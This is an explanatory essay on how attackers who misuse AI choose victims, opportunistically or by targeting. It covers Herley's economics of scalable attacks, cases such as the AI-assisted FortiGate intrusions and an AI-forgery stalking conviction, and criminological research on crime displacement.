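# Opportunistic and Targeted Adversaries in AI Misuse

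## Two ways of choosing a victim

Computer security researchers often sort attackers by how they choose victims. An opportunistic attacker picks victims because they have a weakness the attacker already knows how to exploit. A targeted attacker picks the victim first and then looks for a weakness. The distinction matters for AI misuse, the use of AI systems to harm other people, because a measure that deters one kind of attacker may have little effect on the other.

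Ghost is a strain of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In early 2021 the criminals behind it began attacking organisations whose internet-facing systems ran out-of-date software. A missing update was enough to make an organisation a potential target, and a joint advisory from the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, calls the targeting "indiscriminate".

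Unlike Ghost, APT31, a hacking group linked to China's Ministry of State Security, chooses victims for the information they hold. According to NÚKIB, the Czech cybersecurity agency, which investigated with the country's three intelligence services, the group was most likely behind attacks on one unclassified network of the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs from at least 2022. It has also targeted political bodies in other EU and NATO countries. A furniture company with a weaker network would suit Ghost just as well as a foreign ministry, but it holds no diplomatic correspondence, so it would be of little use to APT31.

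### The definitions

Verizon's 2013 report on data breaches defined opportunistic and targeted attacks. In an opportunistic attack, the attacker has no prior interest in the victims and attacks them because "they exhibited a weakness the attacker knew how to exploit". In a targeted attack, the attacker first chooses the victim and then works out which weaknesses it has.

An investigator who arrives after a breach finds a compromised server and has to infer whether the attacker wanted that server in particular. Verizon's analysts tried to judge this for the breaches of 2012, although their standard coding scheme has no field for it, and classed three-quarters of them as opportunistic.

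Collins, Gates and Kataria (2006) had already made nearly the same distinction in *A Model for Opportunistic Network Exploits*. Their targeted attacker has some knowledge of the target, or interest in it, before the attack begins, while their opportunist sees no difference between targets except their vulnerabilities. They also assume that the opportunist wants as many computers as possible and that the targeted attacker uses skill or inside knowledge against a high-value target. Verizon's later definitions don't include these requirements, which makes them easier to apply. Under them, a thief who robs a single house because it was unlocked is an opportunist, and a jealous ex-husband with no technical ability is a targeted attacker.

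Collins and colleagues also caution that "opportunistic" and "targeted" describe modes of attack, and that one person can use both. For example, somebody might take over thousands of poorly defended machines and later use them in a denial-of-service attack, flooding a chosen website with traffic until it stops responding. The owners of the hijacked machines are victims of an opportunistic attack, while the owner of the website is the victim of a targeted one.

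Collins and colleagues assume that opportunists want many victims, so such attackers should write malicious software for whichever service has the most users. To test this prediction, they studied worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, on five file-sharing networks from January 2003 to December 2005. These worms copied themselves into a user's shared folder under a tempting name, such as that of a current film, and spread when other users downloaded them. The study compared networks of a single type to hold technical difficulty roughly constant. Across computing as a whole, it is hard to tell whether attackers favour Windows because it has so many users or because so many of them manage it poorly.

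The data came from the antivirus company Symantec's public database, which listed both worms and their variants. Most variants are modified versions of existing worms. A network's market share predicted its share of variants but not its share of new worms. A 1% increase in market share attracted an estimated 0.63% more variants. The raw number of users predicted neither.

Collins and colleagues conclude that truly opportunistic attackers modify only those worms that let them reach more users. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the estimate is only a little over twice its standard error and comes from five networks. Apart from size, it also mattered which network it was. FastTrack drew more worms than expected from its market share and eDonkey drew fewer, perhaps because FastTrack was more popular in the United States. People who write a worm from scratch may be choosing for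 reasons other than the number of users, such as knowing one program well.

### Selection is separate from skill

The sophistication of an attacker's tools is a poor guide to whether the attacker singled out the victim, even though the examples of Ghost and APT31 may suggest that opportunists are common criminals and targeted attackers are experts with a government behind them. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), treats the choice of victim and the choice of tools as separate questions. Commodity tools are openly available and fairly simple to use. Bespoke tools take specialist knowledge to develop, and may exploit flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. An attacker who has singled out one organisation will generally still try commodity tools first. Bespoke tools usually become commodity tools once somebody discovers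 their use, sometimes within days.

Opportunists can be skilled or unskilled. In January and February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices, a brand of firewall, in more than 55 countries. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), published by Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, reports that the intruder searched for devices with a management page open to the internet and a weak password, and did not exploit any flaw in the devices themselves. AWS rates the intruder's own ability as low to medium. Commercial AI services supplied attack plans and wrote much of the software. The intruder struggled to adapt when a network differed from the plan, and moved on to other targets when defences were solid.

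AWS judges that a campaign of this size would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. This difference is called uplift, the increase in an attacker's success, speed or reach that comes from using an AI model. Strictly measuring uplift requires a comparison with what the same attacker would have achieved without the model, which nobody has for the FortiGate intruder. AWS based its judgement on the contrast between how much software it found and how often the intruder failed at anything unusual.

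Interlock, a ransomware group, chooses victims in the same way but appears considerably more skilled. Its ransomware first appeared in late September 2024, and it has attacked businesses and critical infrastructure in North America and Europe. CISA (2025) cites the FBI's assessment that the group wants money and that its members "target their victims based on opportunity". ("Target" here means only "attack"; the choice of victim is opportunistic.) The judgement that Interlock is skilled rests on the reach of its operation, and such judgements can be wrong. Verizon's analysts graded the difficulty of break-ins from very low to high, and they warn that the grade reflects the defender's skill and readiness more than the attacker's. An expert has no reason to use an advanced method on a device with a guessable password.

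People tend to overlook unskilled attackers who target a specific person. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) examines how abusers use technology against their partners, drawing on focus groups with 39 survivors of intimate partner violence in New York City and interviews with 50 professionals who work with survivors, such as social workers, lawyers and police officers. It catalogues 27 kinds of attack, many technically trivial. The typical abuser it describes is "UI-bound", meaning that he logs in as an ordinary user and works through the same user interface as anybody else. He may have bought the victim's phone, or he may read her call history on the bill he pays for the family's phone plan. He may guess her password or force her to reveal it. Others install a ready-made tracking app, sometimes one that parents use to monitor their children. All the survivors in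 the study were women and nearly all had left the abuser, so it documents the range of such attacks better than their frequency.

Freed and colleagues argue that abusers like these undermine the usual threat models. A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what they would attack. Designers of a login page typically have a stranger in mind. A password keeps strangers out, but it doesn't stop a husband who knows it and legally owns the phone.

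This kind of attacker can now use AI-generated images. In April 2026 a man in Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, publishing "digital forgeries" and producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio, describes how he harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025 with nude images, some real and some AI-generated. He sent a fake pornographic video of one woman to her co-workers. He also messaged the women's mothers, demanding nude photographs and threatening to circulate explicit images of their daughters if they refused. 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that a court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The Act is a 2025 US law against publishing intimate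 images, including AI forgeries, without consent. He was targeting these particular women, so a stranger with a less private social media account would not have been a substitute.

| | Little technical skill | Considerable technical skill |
|---|---|---|
| Picks victims for a known weakness | The FortiGate intruder of early 2026 | The Interlock ransomware group |
| Picks the victim first | An abusive partner or ex-partner | APT31, against the Czech foreign ministry |

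Skill is also different from resources. The Ohio man needed no budget to know where his victims lived and worked and who their mothers were. An ex-partner already knows these things, but a stranger would have to spend time researching each woman separately. An intelligence service can pay for that time.

Motive is separate from how an attacker chooses victims, and both opportunistic and targeted attackers may be after money. In March 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges against 12 Chinese nationals, including employees of a company called i-Soon. It accuses them of breaking into computers both on the orders of Chinese security agencies and on their own initiative. The alleged victims include the foreign ministries of several Asian governments. According to Fortune (2025), officials said that i-Soon charged the Chinese government between roughly $10,000 and $75,000 for each email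 inbox it broke into. Somebody who hacks an assigned inbox for a fee is a targeted attacker with a financial motive. The break-ins that nobody ordered, in which prosecutors say the hackers stole information first and then tried to sell it to the government, are harder to classify. The hackers may have picked those victims because they were easy to break into, or because their data would fetch a good price.

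### Choosing a victim and choosing a tool

Somebody who misuses AI chooses a model as well as a victim, and may make the two choices in different ways. The Ohio man pursued particular women, but he had plenty of substitutes for any one model. According to prosecutors, he had installed more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone. They do not say why he had so many. He may have been looking for a model that would produce what others refused to, or for better pictures, or he may simply have collected them. The FortiGate intruder was flexible about victims and used at least two commercial AI services for different jobs. The intruder used one to build the tools and do most of the planning, and the other for extra help with moving around inside a network.

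Looking for the weakest victim is therefore different from looking for the weakest-guarded model, though "opportunistic" could describe either. Here it refers only to the choice of victim. Trying one chatbot after another doesn't show whether a person would accept a different victim. The distinction also matters for defence. A company that puts a strong password on its firewall is no longer a target for the FortiGate intruder. If an AI developer's model refuses to make sexual fakes, the Ohio man can't use that model for them, but the woman is still his target and he can try another model.

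Developers have two broad ways of guarding a model. Model safeguards stop the model from giving harmful help, for example by training it to refuse certain requests or by filtering its inputs and outputs. Deployment controls govern who may use the model and how, through identity checks, monitoring, usage limits or account bans. The difference is roughly whether the developer acts on the request or on the customer. For example, a developer might refuse one request for a sexual fake without looking at the account, or might close the account after the tenth such request.

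Deployment controls only work while the developer, or another company that cares about misuse, is running the model. Anybody can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers that training produces, also called weights) and run the model themselves. The developer cannot monitor such a copy or ban its user. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but whoever holds the parameters can alter them.

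### Attackers with a fixed goal

A fixed-goal attacker is committed to an outcome, such as mass casualties, without a particular victim in mind. One example is a person who wants to kill a very large number of people with a biological weapon and does not much care which people. This does not fit Verizon's definition of a targeted attack, because the attacker has singled nobody out. It also does not fit the definition of an opportunistic attack, in which the attacker already knows how to exploit a weakness and looks for people who have it. A fixed-goal attacker may start with no usable method and turn to an AI model to find one.

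Ghost is opportunistic even though its goal is always to make money, because it can get money in any amount and from almost anybody. A ransomware group that fails against one company can make up the loss on the next, and it can live on a run of small ransoms. A fixed-goal attacker who wants mass casualties cannot achieve them through a series of easy crimes. That attacker can change the city, the date and perhaps the weapon, but would still regard a lesser harm as a failure.

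A fixed-goal attacker can come to act like an opportunist or a targeted attacker. One who has a working weapon and wants to attack a crowd may pick the least protected crowd, as an opportunist would. Another may settle on a particular building for its symbolism and become a targeted attacker in the ordinary sense. Until the attacker makes such a choice, defenders have no victim to warn and no particular network or person to protect, so they have to focus on the attacker's means, which include materials, knowledge and any AI model the attacker turns to for help.

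## When attacking many pays and when attacking one pays

A criminal who wants money will usually drop an attack that costs more than it earns, but an attacker set on mass casualties has no reason to. Most internet users neglect basic security precautions, yet most of them come to little harm. In a series of papers from 2010 to 2014, Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that this is because attacks on them would cost criminals more than they earned.

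### What an attack costs

*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014), the most general of Herley's papers, gives the condition for a profitable attack:

E{G} − C > 0

Here G is the gain from an attack, E{G} is the average gain over all attacks, including failed ones, and C is the cost. If one attempt in 50 brings in $1,000 and the rest bring in nothing, the average gain is $20, and an attacker who spends $25 on each attempt loses money. C includes the cost of finding a victim and of turning stolen access into cash.

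Online crime has costs even when a script can run unattended all night. Herley argues that if attacks were free, criminals would attack everybody all the time, and the current amount of spam would seem surprisingly low. Somebody has to write the script and pay for the infrastructure, and a script that finds dozens of victims today won't necessarily find dozens more tomorrow.

Attacks differ in how their total cost grows with N, the number of people attacked. In a scalable attack, reaching twice as many people costs far less than twice as much:

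C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N)

Spam, worms and mass phishing (emails that trick people into giving up passwords) work this way. *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010), Threatpost's report on one of Herley's talks, explains that a phisher with the infrastructure in place pays almost nothing extra to send ten million emails instead of five million.

An attack is non-scalable if it needs work on each victim, which makes its cost proportional to the number of people attacked, C(N) ∝ N. Examples are finding out where somebody went to school to answer a security question, or standing close enough to read a screen. Herley thinks that most types of attack are non-scalable, even though the attacks people see every day are mostly scalable. Scale has drawbacks too, because an email that reaches millions of people also reaches security companies, which can block it, and rival criminals, who can copy it.

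Herley often uses "targeted" for an attacker who works on one person at a time, whereas Verizon uses it for one who picks the victim before looking for a weakness. A swindler who emails everybody and then spends weeks on whoever replies is doing non-scalable work, but is still an opportunist under Verizon's definition.

An attacker can also single out one organisation to reach many people. *Attack Once, Compromise All?* (Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade, 2026) compares two ways of proving identity online. In one, everybody relies on a central certificate authority, and an attacker who steals its secret key can impersonate any user. In the other, called a web of trust, users vouch for one another. In the largest connected group of one such web in 2009, the theft of the best-connected user's key would have directly affected 965 of 39,796 participants, or about 2.4%. The effort an attack requires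 can therefore jump instead of growing smoothly, and one very difficult theft may be worthwhile if everything after it takes almost no effort.

### An hour for each victim

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) illustrates the difference between the two kinds of cost with a spam campaign, documented by other researchers, that sent about 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. Suppose the spammers broke even, so the campaign also cost $2,800. An attacker who has the same budget but spends an hour on each person, at the US minimum wage of $7.25, can reach only 386 people. The spammers reach about 900,000 times as many. If labour cost $1 an hour, the attacker could reach 2,800 people, still far fewer than the spammers.

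An attacker's revenue is N × Y × V, where N is the number of people reached, Y is the yield (the share who fall for it) and V is the average value taken from each victim. Herley gives the yield of drug-selling spam as 8 in 100 million, so this campaign would get about 28 buyers, spending about $100 each. The attacker who works by the hour reaches fewer people and so needs a higher yield or a higher value per victim. At $100 a victim, 28 of the 386 people, or about one in 14, would have to pay just to cover the attacker's time.

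Herley doubts that anybody can compete on yield alone. He cites an experiment in which generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%. That 4.5-fold improvement is small beside a 900,000-fold disadvantage in reach. The comparison is a little unfair to the attacker who works by hand, because even the generic emails did far better than ordinary spam, and 72% is well above one in 14. However, giving away a password is not the same as losing $100. Herley concedes that the very low yields of spam leave some room for a skilled competitor, but adds that the competitor's position worsens over time. Mass attackers flood the market with stolen passwords and hijacked computers, which lowers their value, while an hour of work costs the same as before.

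A spammer might instead personalise the mass emails. Each email in the campaign earned about $0.000008. If personalisation multiplied the yield by 4.5, each would earn less than $0.00003 more, so personalising it would have to cost less than that. In 2010 this ruled out personalising by hand, though Hetzel and colleagues suggest that AI may have made personalisation worthwhile.

The remaining option is to find victims who are worth more. A single victim worth $2,800 would pay for all 386 hours. Herley concludes that this attacker needs value to be concentrated and visible, meaning that a few people have far more than the rest and the attacker can tell who they are. If everybody had $100 to steal, choosing carefully would gain nothing. If fortunes were hidden, the attacker would have to pick people at random and would get the average.

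Wealth is concentrated and partly visible, which helps the attacker, but its concentration also means that most people are not worth an hour's work. According to Herley's 2010 paper, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, but that figure looks too low. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-Crime Surveys*, Dinei Florêncio and Herley say that the richest 1% and the poorest 90% of Americans each hold about a third of the country's wealth. The 9% in between hold the remaining third, so they must have nearly four times the average. The argument doesn't depend on the 2% figure, though, because it needs only a lopsided distribution.

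A target's wealth is also an imperfect guide to how much a criminal can steal. The richest people are well known, but stealing one of their passwords is wasted effort if the thief can't move the money irreversibly.

### Finding a viable target

A target is viable if the attacker can attack it successfully and gain more than the attack costs. Attackers can't see viability directly, so they have to decide whom to attack from signs such as a person's address, job or employer. Herley treats this as a classification problem, like deciding from a test result whether to operate on a patient.

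Call the share of viable people in the population d, for density. The attacker goes after some fraction of the viable people, the true-positive rate (tp), and some fraction of everybody else, the false-positive rate (fp). In a population of N people, the attacks on viable targets number d·tp·N and the wasted ones number (1 − d)·fp·N. If at least a fraction T of all attacks must succeed for the business to pay, then

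d·tp / (d·tp + (1 − d)·fp) ≥ T

Rearranging gives

tp/fp ≥ [T/(1 − T)] × [(1 − d)/d]

When T and d are both small, the right-hand side is close to T/d. The signs that the attacker relies on must therefore be about T/d times as common among viable people as among the rest. Suppose that the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, so T = 1/20, and that one person in 10,000 is viable, so d = 1/10,000. Then T/d is 500. (Without the approximation, it is 526.)

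In a population of a million, 100 people would be viable. An attacker who picks out half of them has 50 victims and can afford 950 wasted attempts. There are 999,900 people who are not viable, so the attacker must leave more than 99.9% of them alone.

Few tests are that good. Herley quotes figures showing that mammograms detect about 94% of breast cancers and wrongly flag about 6.5% of healthy women, a ratio of 14.5. An attacker can usually reach a higher ratio by attacking only the people who show the strongest signs of being viable targets, but then misses most of the viable ones. In one of Herley's examples, one person in 100,000 is viable and the attacker needs one attack in ten to succeed. With Herley's illustrative classifier, the attacker can profit only by leaving more than 99% of viable people alone.

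The same signs also justify less confidence when viable targets are rarer. Suppose one person in 100 is viable, and a set of signs makes the attacker 90% confident that a particular person is viable. The odds were 1 to 99 before the signs and 9 to 1 after, so the signs multiplied the odds by 9 × 99 = 891. If only one person in 100,000 is viable, the odds start at 1 to 99,999, and the same signs raise them to 891 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.9%.

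Herley's 2014 paper gives 0.09% for this example, which is ten times too low. The paper uses an approximation in which the probability equals d multiplied by how many times more common the signs are among viable people than among others. This works when the resulting probability is small but fails at 90%, where it implies that the signs are 90 times as common among viable people instead of 891 times. With the correction, the drop is smaller, but the probability still falls from 90% to about one in 113.

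Herley had already worked out how density affects an attacker who is trying to earn as much as possible in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012). Attacking everybody pays only if

d > C/(G + C)

where G is now the net gain from a viable target and C is the cost of attacking somebody who is not viable. If 1% of people are viable, the gain must be more than 99 times the cost. Otherwise the attacker has to choose, and should keep adding targets, starting with the most promising, until the next one is no longer worth the risk. The table shows the result for an attacker who gains nine times the cost of a failed attack and who, shown one viable and one non-viable person, ranks them correctly 90% of the time.

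| | One person in 10 is viable | One person in 100 is viable |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viable people attacked | 81.8% | 34.0% |
| Share of non-viable people attacked | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Victims as a share of the population | 8.18% | 0.34% |

Viable people are ten times rarer in the right-hand column, but victims are 24 times rarer because the attacker is also choosier. The drop is steeper when the density of viable people is lower. If the gain is 100 times the cost, going from one viable person in 100,000 to one in a million cuts the number of victims by a factor of about 1,000.

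These figures are for an attacker who already knows the density, the gain and the quality of the signs. A real attacker has to learn them by trial and error, which is hardest when viable targets are rare. Learning to tell viable targets from other people takes experience with many of both, so the attacker has to find many viable targets before being able to recognize them.

An attacker may run out of money before the first success. Suppose each attempt costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds, with a gain of $20,000. An attacker who starts with $10,000 can afford 500 attempts and has about a 61% chance of going broke before any of them succeeds. A cautious attacker would pass up this gamble, even though it roughly breaks even on average, and would attack only people who looked much more promising.

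### Why scammers mention Nigeria

In the scam in Herley's title, a stranger emails to offer a share of a fortune and later asks for money to help release it. On a website that catalogues such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the funds and another 34% named some other West African country. Naming Nigeria seems foolish because people associate it so strongly with the scam that Google's suggested searches for the country included "Nigerian Scam". The scammers invent dead relatives and secret deposit boxes, so they could easily claim to live in Switzerland.

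Herley argues that the obviousness helps the scammer. Sending the first email takes almost no effort, but each reply starts a long correspondence that somebody has to conduct by hand. Some people write back, take up days of the scammer's time, and then realise what is going on or refuse to pay. The scammer wants replies only from people gullible enough to pay, but cannot identify them by their email addresses. A ridiculous story helps filter out the others, because anybody who has heard of the scam, looks it up or asks a friend deletes the email. A more believable story would attract more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but Herley expects that the extra wasted correspondence would cost more than the extra victims brought in.

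The scammer thus solves the problem of finding targets by getting victims to identify themselves. This explanation fits the way scammers divide their effort, since emails take little work to send and conversations with the people who reply take much more. But Herley does not test it by comparing the earnings of scammers who name Nigeria with those of scammers who don't. Some scammers may have copied an email that had worked for others, without thinking about false positives. That would be compatible with Herley's account if scammers copied the wordings that earned the most.

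The theory also suggests that people can defend against these scams by answering the emails with no intention of paying, which lowers the density of viable targets among those who reply. Hobbyists called scambaiters already do this by hand, and Herley suggests deliberately doing more of it. The 2014 paper proposes a similar defence for banks, which could create real-looking but empty phantom accounts. Because attackers are so sensitive to density, a modest number of decoys might do a lot of damage to a business that is already barely profitable.

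### Why weak passwords often go unpunished

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Florêncio and Herley, cites a survey in which 90% of people reused passwords across accounts and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet estimates of the share of users who had an account hijacked in a given year were below 5%. Security experts often say that a system is only as strong as its weakest link, but if that applied to every internet user, most people would regularly have accounts hijacked.

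Florêncio and Herley answer that the weakest-link rule describes one attacker facing one person, whom the attacker can study and attack by whatever method works best. Someone who attacks a million people at once has to choose a method that pays across all of them, because exploiting each person's particular weakness would take work on each one. The return depends on the combined defences of all these people, which Florêncio and Herley call a sum-of-efforts defence.

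If a woman uses her dog's name as the password to a bank account containing $100, somebody who knows this can easily take the $100. A criminal who doesn't know has to try the method on everybody. Florêncio and Herley suppose that 1% of people use their dog's name as their banking password, and that a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. Multiplied together, these rates give one open account per million people attacked, or a hundredth of a cent per person if each account holds $100. The attack is also easy to copy. If 100 criminals try it, they all get into the same account and have to share the $100.

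The percentages are invented, and multiplying them assumes the three habits are independent. They may well go together, since someone who posts their dog's name publicly might also be careless about passwords. The true yield could then be many times higher than one in a million, although it would have to be far higher for the attack to be worth running.

Florêncio and Herley apply the same reasoning to stolen Facebook passwords. Many people use the same password at their bank, but the thief still needs to know which bank and which username. If 1% of the stolen passwords also open a bank account and the thief can work out the username in 1% of cases, 1,000 stolen Facebook accounts give a one-in-ten chance of getting into one bank account. Searching 1,000 profiles by hand would be a poor use of the thief's time.

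People with bad passwords therefore benefit from other people's better ones. If everybody except one woman chose strong passwords, trying common passwords on everybody would no longer be profitable, and she could keep "abcdefg". People are also safer when they are careless in different ways. In an example from the 2012 paper, an attacker finds 34% of the viable targets when they all share one weakness. If the same number of people are split equally among 20 weaknesses, the attacker finds only about 2% of the viable targets.

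A weak password is still unsafe, because this protection disappears once a weakness is common and an attacker can check for it automatically. The FortiGate intruder relied on such a weakness. Software can find an exposed management page and try a password on it without anyone learning anything about the owner. The false positives that ruin the dog's-name attack were only a minor problem for this intruder.

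### Turning access into money

Breaking into a bank account is often easier than getting the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so even a thief with thousands of working passwords needs money mules, people who receive the stolen money in their own accounts and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Mules often don't know what they are involved in, and each lasts for only one or two transfers before the bank discovers the fraud. Herley concludes that the number of mules limits this kind of theft more than the number of passwords does. This would explain reports that stolen passwords sell for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts.

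Other stolen goods were worth even less when Herley was writing. Criminals who hijacked computers could sell access to them for $100 to $180 per thousand. A network of hijacked machines that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. Hackers spent several hours attacking the journalist Mat Honan, wiping his devices and taking over his Twitter account. Honan later wrote that they could have gone on to his bank accounts, but Herley thinks they would have been disappointed if they had tried to make money from what they had.

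This bottleneck changes which defences matter. A bank's fraud checks protect a customer even after a thief has her password, whether he guessed it, bought it or tricked her into revealing it. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, studied how spammers get paid. In Rik Farrow's *Interview with Stefan Savage*, he says that researchers in his field had not understood how these criminals made money, and that the field's technical countermeasures "played minor roles, at best".

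Ransomware has since weakened Herley's case. His 2014 paper gives it only one sentence, saying that it works best on people without good backups. A ransomware group doesn't need mules to empty bank accounts, or a buyer for what it steals, because it sells victims' files back to them. Files that are worthless to everybody else can bring in a large ransom if a hospital or factory cannot operate without them. This makes many more organisations viable targets, and it helps explain why groups like Ghost and Interlock can profit while taking victims as they find them. The profit condition still applies to these groups, but both the average gain and the density of viable targets have gone up.

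### Attackers who do not need a profit

Herley's model covers people who attack for money. Florêncio and Herley say their model excludes attackers who know the victim and those who act out of revenge, curiosity or a desire for fame. It also excludes anyone who is after one particular person, and "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's name for well-resourced intruders, often working for governments, who keep trying to get into a chosen organisation. These exclusions cover most of the attackers who would count as targeted under Verizon's definition.

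An abusive husband already has his target, so it makes no difference to him whether one person in 100 or one in a million uses a dog's name as a password. If his wife does, he already knows the name. He also doesn't have to turn access into money, because reading her messages may be all he wants.

Spies have budgets, and their contractors need to make a profit. US officials say the hacking company i-Soon charged at least about $10,000 for an email inbox, enough to pay for nearly 1,400 hours of work at the minimum wage in Herley's spam example. The condition E{G} − C > 0 still holds for the company, but G is now the fee, which depends on what the client wants to know, so an official with no money in the bank can be well worth attacking.

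A terrorist who wants mass casualties doesn't need attacks to pay on average. One success may be enough, and the money spent on earlier failures matters only if it leaves too little for another attempt. Finite savings, skill and time still limit such a person, but a lack of profit isn't a reason for them to quit, as it would be for a thief.

The formula would predict very little if G stood for whatever the attacker values, including revenge or a massacre, because nobody can measure how much a stalker values revenge except by seeing how far he goes. Herley points out that if the gain were infinite, the profit condition would rule nothing out. The defender would then face the traditional threat model, in which the attacker keeps trying until something works and every weakness matters. A woman whose former husband is determined to read her email is close to that position, and other people's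 stronger passwords don't protect her.

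## What offenders do when they are blocked

Herley's profit condition predicts when a thief will drop an attack, but not what he does next. He may try the house next door, come back next week, take up another crime or go home. Criminologists have studied this for decades, mostly in burglary, car theft and street drug dealing, and have usually found that blocked offenders don't always move on, contrary to what many people assume. If they always did, locks and patrols would only change who gets robbed.

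### How a situation produces a crime

In 1979 Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory, which holds that a crime requires a likely offender and a suitable target to be in the same place at the same time, with no capable guardian present. The guardian can be a police officer but is more often a neighbour or somebody at home. Cohen and Felson used the theory to explain why crime in the United States rose after the Second World War although people were getting richer. More people spent the day away from home, and more of what they left there was light enough to carry off. Crime can therefore rise without any increase in the number of people willing to commit it. Keeping offenders and targets apart can likewise reduce crime without reducing the number of willing offenders.

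Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke's rational choice view concerns how an offender decides what to do once he has found a target. They assume that offenders weigh effort, risk and reward, but hastily and with poor information. A burglar, for example, has a few seconds to look at a door and can only guess what is behind it. Cornish and Clarke call this "limited rather than normative rationality" (quoted in Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019, *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*). In 1987 they applied the idea to displacement, in which a blocked offender switches to another victim, place, time, method or tool. On this view, displacement depends on how badly the offender wants to offend, how familiar he is with the alternatives and whether any are within reach.

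Situational crime prevention, which Clarke developed, applies these ideas by changing offenders' surroundings rather than trying to reform them. The changes make a crime take more effort, carry more risk or bring less reward. A shop can keep expensive goods behind the counter, and a council can light a car park. Another method is to withhold the tools of a crime, as an AI developer does when it trains a model to refuse to write malicious software.

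Nick Tilley argues that security must prevent some crime, because crime would surely rise if everybody removed every lock, alarm and guard tomorrow. He disagrees with some criminologists who trace crime to the offender's character and expect security measures to fail because a person bent on crime will find another opportunity. His thought experiment is a good argument against complete displacement for security as a whole, although a particular lock might still only send the burglar next door.

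Interviews with offenders support this. In a 1984 study by Bennett and Wright, only 43% of the burglars interviewed said they would look for another opportunity if something stopped them. Some saw the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. After a police crackdown in a London park, street prostitutes told another researcher that they had stopped working there and had not moved elsewhere because the next suitable area was too far away. David Weisburd and colleagues studied drug dealing and prostitution in Jersey City, where offenders worried about moving into places that other offenders controlled. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary, policing these markets did not push them into nearby areas. Researchers can interview only the offenders they find, so these accounts are better evidence of offenders' reasons than of how many offenders respond in each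 way.

### Displacement and its opposite

Blocked offenders can adapt in several ways, and preventing one form of displacement does not rule out another. *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a review by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, covers studies published up to March 2021 and distinguishes six forms. The table gives an example of each, all from CREST except the one about alleys, which comes from a 2004 study by Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield.

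| Form | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | The place | Offenders moved to streets near those the police patrolled |
| Temporal | The time | Offenders shifted their hours around patrols they thought were temporary |
| Target | The victim | After households marked their property, burglaries of businesses rose |
| Tactical | The method | After a scheme restricted access to the backs of houses, burglars more often used the front |
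| Functional | The type of crime | After households fitted anti-burglary devices, robbery and vehicle theft rose |
| Perpetrator | The person who commits the crime | After Rotterdam's port tightened its security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking |

A measure can be worthwhile even if it displaces some crime. In the study of the houses, burglars took some time to switch to the front, and burglary in the area still fell substantially. Barr and Pease (1990) call displacement benign if the new crimes do less harm than the old ones, as when a burglar takes up shoplifting, and malign if they do more harm.

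A measure can also reduce crime beyond the people or places it protects, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. *Diffusion of crime control benefits* (Clarke and Weisburd, 1994) gives two possible reasons, deterrence and discouragement. Offenders are deterred when they know the risk has gone up but not exactly where, so they avoid more places than they need to. They are discouraged when they overestimate how much harder the crime has become and decide it is no longer worth the trouble. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes a university that installed video surveillance in its car parks. Crime fell more widely than the cameras could explain, probably because potential offenders had heard about the cameras but did not know their limitations.

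Both mechanisms rely on offenders having poor information, which the rational choice view already assumes. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect displacement more than diffusion. The two can also happen together. After a crackdown on a few streets, burglars might stop breaking into homes across the whole neighbourhood, while some of them start stealing cars there.

### What the reviews found

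*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) has the largest count. It reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures, which contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved (displacement) or benefits had spread (diffusion). There were signs of displacement in 26% of the observations and of diffusion in 27%. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, where crime had moved, the amount displaced was on average smaller than the amount prevented.

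These percentages are only a rough guide. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, many of the evaluations had designs too weak to support a confident judgement, and the reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. Most of the evidence also concerns movement from one place to another, although the forms of displacement that researchers studied least turned up most often when they looked. Displacement appeared in 23% of the observations about place, compared with 33% of those about a change of target and 36% of those about a shift in time. Changes of target made up 14% of the 574 observations and shifts in time only 5%, or about 29, so the 36% figure could easily be off by a lot.

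CREST's figures are much higher. Of 69 studies that tried to measure displacement, 38 (55%) found some, and 30 of the 33 that tried to measure diffusion (91%) found it. The figures are higher partly because CREST counts a whole study as positive if it found any form of displacement, whereas Guerette and Bowers counted each observation separately. CREST concludes that diffusion is the more likely outcome, but this comparison is shaky. About half as many studies tried to measure diffusion, and researchers may have been more likely to look for it where they already suspected it. More studies found displacement (38) than diffusion (30).

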